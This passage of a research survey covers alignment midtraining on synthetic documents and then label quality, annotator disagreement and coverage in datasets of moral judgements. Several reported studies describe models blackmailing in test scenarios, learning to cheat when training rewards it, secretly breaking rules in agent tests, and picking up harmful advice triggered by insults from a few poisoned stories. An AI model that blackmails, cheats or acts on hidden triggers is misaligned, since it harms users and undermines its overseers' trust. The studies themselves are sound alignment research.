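The constitution documents imitate blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and reports like those a student might write about a country's constitution. Some are neutral or critical, because some real writing about the constitution would be too. To compare formats, the researchers turned each document into a chat where a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content.

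Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining and learns from chat mainly how to use them. If it practises giving answers it has no basis for, it may learn the facts, but it may also learn that the assistant makes things up.

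A model can know a constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed more than its wording. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team went many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities.

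Their later documents improved conduct on most of the four tests, while chat examples improved it on all four, and the two together often did better than either alone. Removing repeated plots seemed to help. In many early documents, a character criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right all along, which may have made it unclear whether Gemini's action was good.

### Human characters can have the same effect

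The hypothesis above concerns AI characters, but *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a chatbot can also pick up traits from human characters in stories. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9 per cent.

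In another experiment, narration alone affected which tasks a model chose. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about a helper whose body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets, but who never said so and always gave good advice. The model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 per cent of the time after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets and 16 per cent after stories about helpers who didn't. This supports Anthropic's view that describing a character's state of mind can teach a model something that the character's words and actions don't.

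Characters who resemble the assistant have more influence on the model. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. A story about a cold, unhelpful AI that does the right thing may therefore teach the model less than one about a warm, helpful AI that does the same. In ordinary fiction, a helpful and charming villain might be a worse influence than an openly nasty one.

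These stories made up all the fine-tuning data, and no later training had a chance to weaken their effect before the tests.

### What survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a larger model, using Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many bad ones and a third on neither. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not affect the models' behaviour.

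On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the first study. These two models scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The good documents led to less blackmail, but the bad ones led to better answers on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. The three models had similar average scores on tests in which they acted as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

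Models trained on either set of documents had chat scores at least as high as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may help by making the subject more salient to the model, however the AIs in the documents behave. If so, the effect came from the documents' topic and depended little on how the examples were labelled.

#### Conflicting examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about AIs that follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly, and others read about AIs that always pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, and tested them on assignments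 where the two differed.

How the models resolved this ambiguity depended on the documents. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the fair crew 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones in which the AI violated the charter by picking a cheaper crew. This time the model chose the fair crew 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

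The 164 assignments were only two per cent of the total, but they mattered because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. All 164 favoured profit, so a model that aimed to save money would get every assignment right, while a model that followed the charter would get 164 wrong. Developers could easily create the same situation by accident if most training tasks reward honest work and a few can be passed only by cheating.

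Documents don't seem to offer much protection when a model's training rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect theirs to stop a model from learning to cheat in that case. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misconduct that can follow once a model has learned to cheat.

#### Rules without demonstrations

The main reason to use documents is to teach rules that later examples never show, and Baines and colleagues also tested whether this works. They fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, training on documents about the charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

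The effect also depended on the later training method. With a different model, the charter documents raised the rate of fair choices by 34 percentage points when followed by fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew. Nearly all these results come from one invented task and a single training run per setting, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real assistant.

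In 2026, Li, Wichers and colleagues published Model Spec Midtraining, a method that trains a model on documents about its specification (the developer's description of how it should behave) and then fine-tunes it on chat examples. Google DeepMind, which based its own method on theirs, reports that they found that the documents shape what the model learns from the examples, and that explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help it generalise. Baines and colleagues confirm the first finding with their ambiguous assignments. Their other results suggest that the method works best when the chat examples are complete and consistent.

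#### Unrelated training

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) studies compassion for animals because ordinary safety training barely covers it. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers. A language model scored both versions' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

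| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead over the questions and answers disappeared after 5,000 examples. The score of the model trained on documents fell sharply and then rose slightly, while the other model's score rose by 11 points without any further training about animals. General practice at answering questions apparently improves scores on this test, so it's hard to say how much compassion either model had left. The documents also had an advantage in the first comparison, because they provided 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the questions and answers provided 0.19 million.

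The study does support one part of the hypothesis. Documents saying that AI assistants naturally care about animals raised the score more than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

### Telling models things that aren't true

Those documents also credited Berkeley researchers with discovering that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems develop empathy for other species. The researchers had put this finding into the template themselves. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that capable models may recognise synthetic documents as fabricated, partly because nothing else in their training text refers to the documents, and may come to distrust the people who made them.

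A reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It cites earlier work in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. That may change as models improve, though the warning that alignment pretraining could backfire is also speculation so far. Anthropic avoids some of the problem by making its stories clearly fictional, so they can show an AI behaving well without claiming that it happened. It also instructs Claude not to invent facts about the world in the other documents.

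### Why the results differ

| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens about AIs making good choices | 6.9 billion parameters | Chat examples and preference pairs, some about safety | Two-option questions | Bad choices at 9%, compared with 34% without the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Over 300 million tokens about the constitution, with stories | Claude, size unpublished | General chat | Blackmail scenarios | From over 60% to 25% |
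| OpenAI | 340 million tokens from the first study | Similar to o4-mini | Maths, coding and reasoning, no safety training | Questions, chats and agent tasks | Gain on the questions, no consistent gain elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | Documents about Gemini's traits | Gemini 3 Flash | Chat examples of the same traits | Four chat and agent tests | Gains on most |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens about a charter | About 110 billion parameters | Examples of the task | Choices between fairness and cost | 90% fair, or 13% after conflicting examples |
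| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 5 million tokens on animal welfare | 8 billion parameters | Unrelated instructions | 26 written questions | Lead gone after 5,000 examples |

The findings of the first study and OpenAI's conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that good documents improved answers to the multiple-choice questions, and only OpenAI tested chats and agents. The simplest explanation is that these particular documents mostly affect situations like the ones they describe. OpenAI's model also blackmailed less after training on the good documents, which agrees with Anthropic's result. The main disagreement is over whether the benefit extends much beyond such situations.

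Later training could explain some of the difference in results. In a separate test, Anthropic trained a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted throughout. Google DeepMind followed its documents with examples of the same traits. If documents mainly help a model interpret later examples of good conduct, OpenAI's model had none to interpret, because OpenAI deliberately left them out of later training.

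The documents differ in content too. Anthropic's explain a whole set of values and why Claude should hold them, and many are about Claude by name, while the ones OpenAI used describe single decisions by many invented AIs. *Story Imprinting* suggests that a model learns more from characters who resemble it, so Claude may learn more from documents about Claude than from documents about AIs in general. Baines and colleagues varied the documents and the later training separately, but only in invented tasks. No study in the table compared models trained on Anthropic's documents with models trained on the ones OpenAI used while keeping the later training the same, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

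The effect that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found may have faded because they used only about a thousandth as much text as Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest a different reason, which is that they added the documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues began earlier. This seems less likely, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a pretrained model in another experiment, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced its compassion score as well. Model size explains little, because the successes and the failures each include both small and large models.

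Two results remain puzzling. Bad examples sometimes led to better conduct than no examples, both in OpenAI's tests and in one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Fiction unrelated to the test worked for Anthropic but hardly at all for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories were much shorter and its models much more capable, and either difference could explain the differing results. Training a Claude model on Hyperstition's long stories, or a 6.9-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's short ones, would help show which.

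## Label quality: disagreement, error and shortcuts

All these sources depend on somebody's judgement, and a model trained on their labels learns the faults in those labels too. Suppose five annotators read about a nurse who tells a frightened patient that a risky operation is minor. One clicks the wrong button. Two others disagree because one puts honesty first and the other puts comfort first. All five may also judge the nurse less harshly because the story calls her kind, so their labels partly reflect that word rather than what she did.

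### What more annotators can fix

Extra annotators are good at correcting slips. If five annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that most of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) ≈ 0.94

The same calculation gives very different results for the other two faults. In the table, the annotators who disagree split 60 to 40, and shared bias leaves each annotator with only a 30 per cent chance of being right.

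| Fault | What the majority has to find | One annotator | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The right label | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Reasonable disagreement | The more popular label | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| Shared bias | The right label | 30% | 16% | 8% |

When opinion splits 60 to 40, a larger panel identifies the majority view more reliably, but the 40 per cent who disagree haven't made a mistake. When annotators share a bias, adding more of them makes the result worse because the majority becomes more certain to repeat the error. If every annotator would always make the same mistake, the size of the panel has no effect.

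A researcher can check whether an unusual label is a mistake by asking the annotator to defend it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset built this way. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs and explained their answers. All four then assessed whether each label and explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably not if other annotators find it reasonable. This method takes far more work than a vote, because the 1,933 explanations needed 7,732 further judgements.

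### Combining judgements

Suppose three of the five annotators accept what the nurse did and two don't.

| Method | Result for the nurse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable | Hides the two objections |
| Discarding disputed examples | No label | Removes hard cases |
| Weighting annotators by reliability | Depends on who voted which way | Treats dissent as error |
| Keeping the distribution | 60% acceptable, 40% unacceptable | Needs several annotators per example |

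Majority voting can introduce contradictions into a corpus even when every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two sentences with the same offensive phrase may go to different annotators and receive opposite labels. A classifier trained on the majority labels then gets conflicting examples without the information about annotators that would explain the conflict.

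Discarding disputed examples, as Frazier and colleagues did with *Plotto*, leaves a corpus of easier ones. For example, a corpus might have 600 clear cases, on which 95 per cent of people agree, and 400 contested ones, on which they split 60 to 40, with five votes on each case.

| Votes that must match | Clear cases kept | Contested cases kept | Contested share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 600 | 400 | 40% |
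| 4 of 5 | 586 | 170 | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 464 | 35 | 7% |

The 170 contested cases that pass the four-vote rule look as clear as the rest, and about 35 of them are labelled with the less popular verdict because the panel happened to be unusual. Requiring all five votes removes most contested cases but also discards almost a quarter of the clear ones. The absence of hard cases can't be detected with a test made from the same corpus.

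Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method of weighting annotators in 1979. A simple version goes like this:

1. Start with the majority label for each example.
2. Estimate how often each annotator matches those labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who match more often.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the labels stop changing.

If the three people who accepted the nurse's conduct are each right 60 per cent of the time and the two who objected are each right 90 per cent of the time, "unacceptable" is the more likely label despite having fewer votes. The odds in its favour are (0.9 / 0.1)² / (0.6 / 0.4)³ = 24 to 1, assuming that both labels were equally likely at the start.

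Estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement with others works well when somebody is careless, but it can't distinguish a careless person from a thoughtful one with an unusual view. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite an earlier finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In a panel made up mostly of crowd workers, this method would rate the activists as unreliable.

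Keeping the whole distribution of votes avoids choosing a single label, but five votes give only a rough estimate of opinion. When the true split is 60 to 40, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points.

### Modelling each annotator

Another approach is to train a model to predict each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. They gave BERT a separate output layer for each annotator and trained that layer only on the posts the annotator had labelled, while training the shared part of the network on every post. The final label was the majority vote of the 18 predictions.

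This version scored 0.59 (F1) at predicting the annotators' majority label, compared with 0.57 for a model trained on majority labels alone, and took about two minutes longer to train. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long as training the shared version. The separate models scored 0.54 because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

The results were less convincing for emotions in Reddit posts. The new version did better on two of six emotions, or on four after the researchers dropped annotators who had given few labels. Most of the differences were small.

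Its clearer advantage is in recognising doubtful cases. If the model predicts that a share *p* of annotators would call a post hateful, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how divided the predicted labels are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. This measure averaged 0.049 when the model's answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a developer could send the divided cases to a person. However, the method needs annotators who each label many posts. The annotators in this dataset labelled about 4,800 each on average, and many crowd workers label far fewer.

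Newer methods are meant to need fewer labels from each annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, so that those who have labelled few examples can share a model. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which several entries gave a language model an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict the next one. The competition covered sarcasm, irony and similar judgements about language, so it's uncertain how well these methods would work for judgements about conduct.

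*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict how annotators would split on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, which could let developers do without the annotators. Asking a model what share of annotators would say yes worked better than asking it for a verdict ten times and counting the answers. Models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers came closer to the real split than ordinary chat models in 62 per cent of matched comparisons on randomly chosen examples, but in only 18 per cent on examples that strongly divided people. Training on problems with one right answer may make a model worse at recognising when a question has no single right answer.

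### Where models and people diverge

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared human and model opinion on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's language, and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. For each dilemma they counted how many readers found the conduct acceptable, using 51,776 judgements in total, about 32 per dilemma. They then asked each model for as many verdicts as readers had given. The gap is the difference between the shares of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable", so shares of 70 and 95 per cent give a gap of 0.25.

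The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for a panel of different models. A program that tossed a coin for every answer, or one that always gave the majority's verdict, would also have an average gap of about 0.25, because the dilemmas are spread evenly over levels of consensus from 50 to 100 per cent.

The results are more useful when broken down by how much readers agreed. Where nearly all readers agreed, the models mostly agreed with them, which random guessing wouldn't achieve. Where readers split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving one answer, usually "acceptable". Asking a model the same question repeatedly therefore won't reveal how divided people are. The wider gap doesn't show that the models reason worse about hard cases, though, since some widening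 is inevitable for any labeller that sticks to a single verdict.

The models' reasons drew on a narrower range of values too. Their ten most common values made up 82 per cent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35 per cent for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and under 6 per cent of people's.

Russo and colleagues reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, chosen according to how often people invoke those values on that topic. They took these frequencies from the human explanations in the same dataset, so a developer would first have to collect such explanations, and the method might do less well on new dilemmas.

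### How wording and format change a model's verdict

A labeller should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from the same forum. A fifth model rewrote the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave the verdicts. These four models changed their verdicts in about 8 per cent of cases even when the post stayed the same, so only figures above 8 per cent in the table clearly show an effect.

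| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as cutting a sentence or mentioning the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line, such as saying that friends approve | 10.8% |
| Retelling without the forum's language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which comes before the user's message | 22.5% |
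| Giving no instructions and reading a verdict into the model's advice | 55.0% |

The 55 per cent figure partly reflects measurement problems. Another model had to turn the free advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same task on a sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). About a fifth of the unprompted answers to unedited posts gave no verdict. Still, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent when the instructions were removed, so labels collected this way would tend to favour the narrator.

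In one post, a man questions whether his girlfriend should have tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. Some persuasive lines add evidence, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake, but a change caused by moving the instructions is harder to excuse.

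Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed in 9 per cent of cases. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed in 54 per cent, although the paper elsewhere gives this figure as 30 per cent. Four models built to reason at length were no more consistent, changing 19 per cent of their verdicts when the format changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so the study can't show that models are less consistent than people, who might also react to a change of viewpoint.

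Running one model several times doesn't solve this. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96 per cent of the posts, yet changed 39 per cent of its verdicts when the instructions were moved. Five runs of one model resemble one annotator voting five times, so the 94 per cent in the majority-vote calculation doesn't apply to them. It would be safer to vary the wording, the format and the model, and to have people review any example whose label changes. Dropping those examples would remove the hard cases again.

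### Clues that stand in for conduct

Even when the labels are right, a classifier may learn something other than conduct from them. In the hate-speech experiment by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the model trained on majority labels and the one with a separate layer for each annotator gave different answers on 1,945 posts. In 58 per cent of these, the majority-label model wrongly flagged a harmless post, usually one containing a slur or the name of a social group. The other model made this mistake less often, but the harmless posts it flagged also tended to mention such groups, so both models had partly learned to detect who a post was about.

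A classifier can also learn to predict labels from tone. Suppose a corpus has 100 stories containing the word "kindly", and 90 of them describe acceptable conduct. A classifier can label 90 correctly from that word alone. Writers can remove this clue by pairing examples. For every story in which a man kindly returns a purse, they add one in which he kindly keeps it. The word then appears equally often with both labels, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence. ETHICS and Moral Stories both use such pairs.

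Pairs remove only the clues that their writers think of. If every good action in a corpus happens to be longer than its partner, the classifier can use length. Developers can look for such clues automatically with adversarial filtering. They have a simple classifier label examples it wasn't trained on, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did to find hard examples for the ETHICS Hard Test. They then remove the easy examples, which are the ones it labels correctly and confidently, since a simple clue was probably enough. Mislabelled examples tend to remain, as they may have in the Hard Test, so developers should recheck the labels before training.

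Neither method helps if the annotators themselves responded to the clue. If they excused the nurse because the story called her kind, the label is already biased. A developer could measure the word's effect by showing one group the story with "kind" and another group the story without it, then comparing their verdicts. Adding more annotators who read the same version would not reveal this effect.

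### Crowd workers who paste chatbot answers

The older crowd-written corpora predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A developer who commissions one now can't assume that people wrote it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and six of those had kept such answers without marking them.

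How often crowd workers use AI depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded copying and pasting during a short survey in July and August 2025 and asked people whether they had used AI. The researchers suspected chatbot use by 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific, a platform designed for research, and by 84 per cent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm any individual case, and many of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may have inflated that platform's figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with submitted text for 928 people on Prolific and found that about 9 per cent had probably used AI or other outside help.

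Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports much lower figures from a study that Prolific funded. The study flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. But it looked for software that completes whole surveys, not people who paste in a few answers, so it doesn't contradict the other two.

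*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors who help train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, though it doesn't give a rate. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In a panel of five whose other members are right 80 per cent of the time, one rater who chooses at random lowers the majority's accuracy from 94 to 90 per cent, and one who always picks the wrong answer lowers it to 82. Where only one rater judges each pair, there are no other ratings to correct these errors.

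Answers pasted from a chatbot cause a different problem because they resemble one another. If three of five workers use the same chatbot and get the same verdict, that verdict wins the majority vote. Agreement and kappa both rise, although the panel has fewer independent opinions.

The estimates of chatbot use come from surveys with written answers. Annotators have less reason to paste in a chatbot's answer when they only have to click "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and carelessness may be the bigger risk in such tasks. People whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for everyone else, although the chatbots could answer it easily.

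Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, and none seemed to use it. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell but was still at least 27 per cent, and 29 per cent of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

### People and models as labellers

Models have an advantage over people in most tests of labelling because predicting the majority verdict earns a higher score. Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on a dilemma. A model that always gives the majority verdict will match a randomly chosen reader 60 per cent of the time, while a second randomly chosen reader will match the first 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model therefore scores higher than a person, even though its labels leave out the view of 40 per cent of readers.

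GPT-4 also did better than human annotators at labelling scenes in the MACHIAVELLI games for things such as deception or physical harm. That is a different task from deciding who was to blame in a family quarrel. Neither Russo and colleagues nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested which labels would train a better-behaved model, and both used models from 2025 or earlier.

On this evidence, a model can reasonably label conduct that nearly everyone judges alike, provided that people check a sample and the label stays the same when the format changes. For contested conduct, a developer who wants to know what people think still has to ask them, and five votes are too few. The standard error for a 60 to 40 split is 22 points with five votes and falls to 9 with 32 readers, as in the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used.

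## Coverage: what each source leaves out, and what pooling them achieved

Coverage is the share of situations a deployed model will meet that resemble at least one of its training examples. Accurate labels help little in the remaining situations. If a company trains a model on family quarrels and then uses it in a payroll office, even correct labels won't help when a manager asks the model to backdate a contract.

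### Ways to estimate coverage

Any estimate of coverage needs a sample of what users will ask the model to do. A company can take one from its logs, while outside researchers usually have to guess.

The cheapest method is to count topics. A developer sorts both the training examples and the sample of real use into topics, then looks for topics that are common in use and rare in training. If *u* is a topic's share of real use and *c* is the share of that topic's situations with a similar training example, then

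coverage = the sum of *u* × *c* over all topics

For example, half of an assistant's conversations might be about personal life (90 per cent covered), 40 per cent about office work (30 per cent covered) and 10 per cent about tasks with tools (none covered). Coverage is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.57. The lack of coverage for tool tasks lowers the figure by at most 10 points, although an assistant that can send emails and delete files can do more damage than one that only talks.

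To decide whether a situation has a similar example, a developer can measure the distance to the nearest one. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The developer counts a situation as covered if its nearest example scores above some threshold, such as 0.8. The threshold is a guess until people have checked a sample of pairs. A bigger problem is that changing one word can reverse a label. "Killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child" would probably get similar vectors, so a corpus with only one of them would appear to cover the other.

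Training on one source and testing on another gets closer to what a developer wants to know. The classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* did somewhat better than chance on *Plotto*. But a poor result can have several causes. A classifier trained on the comic might fail on forum posts, even if the situations are alike, because the labels mean different things. The comic's editors decide who is well behaved, while forum readers decide who is to blame.

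### The sources side by side

The table compares the main collections. A single year is the year of publication.

| Collection | Size | Label format | Who judged | Typical situations | Period and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 1,387 captions | Acceptable or not | The strip's editors | Childhood manners | 1995–2017, English |
| MORABLES | 709 fables and short stories | A moral | Authors and translators | Animals and people in short tales | Mostly traditional, English |
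| Jiminy Cricket | 25 games | Good or bad, in three degrees | Students | Adventures and puzzles | 1980s, English |
| Social Chemistry | 292,000 rules | Rule of thumb | Crowd workers | Everyday life in a sentence | 2020, English |
| Moral Stories | 12,000 stories | One good and one bad action | Crowd workers, nearly all American | Short invented scenes | 2020, English |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | Mostly yes/no | Crowd workers in three countries | Short, clear-cut scenes | 2020, English |
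| Scruples | 32,766 anecdotes | Count of each verdict | Forum readers | Quarrels with family, partners and friends | 2018–2019, English |
| Helpful and Harmless | About 162,000 pairs | Preference pair | American crowd workers and freelancers | Requests for help, attempts to provoke harm | 2022, English |
| Constitutional AI | 182,831 pairs | Preference, as a probability | A language model | Attempts to provoke harm | 2022, English |
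| Anthropic's advice data | 3 million tokens | Model answer | Claude, using its constitution | Users with ethical dilemmas | 2026, mainly English |
| Tice and colleagues' documents | 5.5 billion tokens | Narrated story or article | A language model | AI systems facing high-stakes choices | 2026, mainly English |

Most of the human judgements of conduct are a sentence or two long and concern private life. The comic covers a narrow range of subjects, even for a collection about manners. Of the 772 panels that Al Nahian and colleagues sorted by principle in 2022, 42 per cent were about friendliness, respect or cleanliness, and 5 per cent were about obeying the law.

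Professional duties are much rarer. ETHICS includes duties that come with a role, but describes them in single sentences. An accountant who finds a false invoice needs to know whom to tell, what she may disclose and what the law requires, and "it's wrong to lie" doesn't answer any of those questions. The doctors' criteria in HealthBench are an exception, but only for one profession. Judgments about institutional policies, such as how a housing office ranks its applicants, are rarer still, and nearly all labels are about what one person did.

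Only the newest, model-written data includes examples of an AI using tools. Examples about people can't simply replace these. Readers might admire an employee who sends her firm's files to a journalist to expose a fraud, but a developer may not want its model to do the same after misreading one email.

Model-written examples let a developer plan coverage. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) started with more than 50,000 generated dilemmas, sorted them into 17 topics and took 80 from each, for a total of 1,360. This stops a few popular topics from dominating. However, the topics came from the dilemmas, so the method can't add a subject that the model never wrote about. The researchers had also excluded any value that came up in fewer than 100 dilemmas.

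### Forty-seven topics on one forum

The most detailed count of the dilemmas people actually post comes from r/AmItheAsshole. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall et al., 2022) draws on 108,307 posts from June 2013 to April 2020. It identifies topics in the 102,998 posts from before 2020 and sets aside the rest for testing.

1. A program grouped the posts into 70 clusters according to which words tend to occur together. One post can belong partly to several clusters.
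2. Three researchers independently named each cluster after looking at its most typical words and some of its posts. They merged clusters with the same name and set aside three on which they couldn't agree. This left 47 topics, including family, money, pets and manners.
3. The researchers recruited 285 people online to read posts and pick the topics that fitted. On the posts from 2020, 82 per cent of answers included at least one of the program's top two topics.

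The 47 topics account for 93.5 per cent of the forum's posts before 2020. That figure doesn't measure how much of moral life the forum covers, because topics drawn from posts can't include anything that people don't post about. For example, there is no topic for medical dilemmas. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such dilemmas in daily life, but they are not rare for nurses. The forum is also meant for non-violent conflicts, which excludes many of the most serious wrongs.

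A corpus can include every topic and still have few examples of some combinations. Most posts on the forum combine at least two topics, such as family and money. The 47 topics can form 1,081 pairs, but only 396 have 50 posts or more. Some of the rarer pairs, such as restaurants and education, may also be rare in life, but others may matter to a user who faces them.

The mix also depends on when researchers collect the posts. In a sample from the last three days of 2019, family and celebrations were more common than usual, and school and driving less so, as one might expect just after Christmas. Researchers may then narrow the range of topics further. Chen and colleagues chose 135 dilemmas for their 2026 experiment from 32 of the 47 topics, keeping the topics that people discuss often and that matter in everyday life. This makes sense for a study of ordinary judgement, but in training data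 it would remove the topics that already have the fewest examples.

### Norms that change

Labels can also go out of date. The posts in Scruples end in April 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. At that time, few people would have objected to someone with a slight cough visiting their grandmother. A year later, many would have called it reckless. The older collections also lack situations that hadn't arisen yet, such as using a chatbot to write a letter of condolence.

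A developer can test whether old labels still match current opinion by having people relabel a sample of the examples and counting how many verdicts change. But relabelling only brings the labels into line with current opinion, which may also be wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that slavery once had institutional support. A model trained on the majority's verdicts at the time would have learned to accept slavery, and the abolitionists' objections would have counted as errors.

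### Conduct that is better than acceptable

Examples of admirable conduct are scarce too. None of the forum's five verdicts expresses praise, and the best a poster can get is to be cleared of blame. A man who politely refuses to lend his brother money and a man who gives his brother a kidney could both receive NTA. In Moral Stories, the good action only has to respect the norm.

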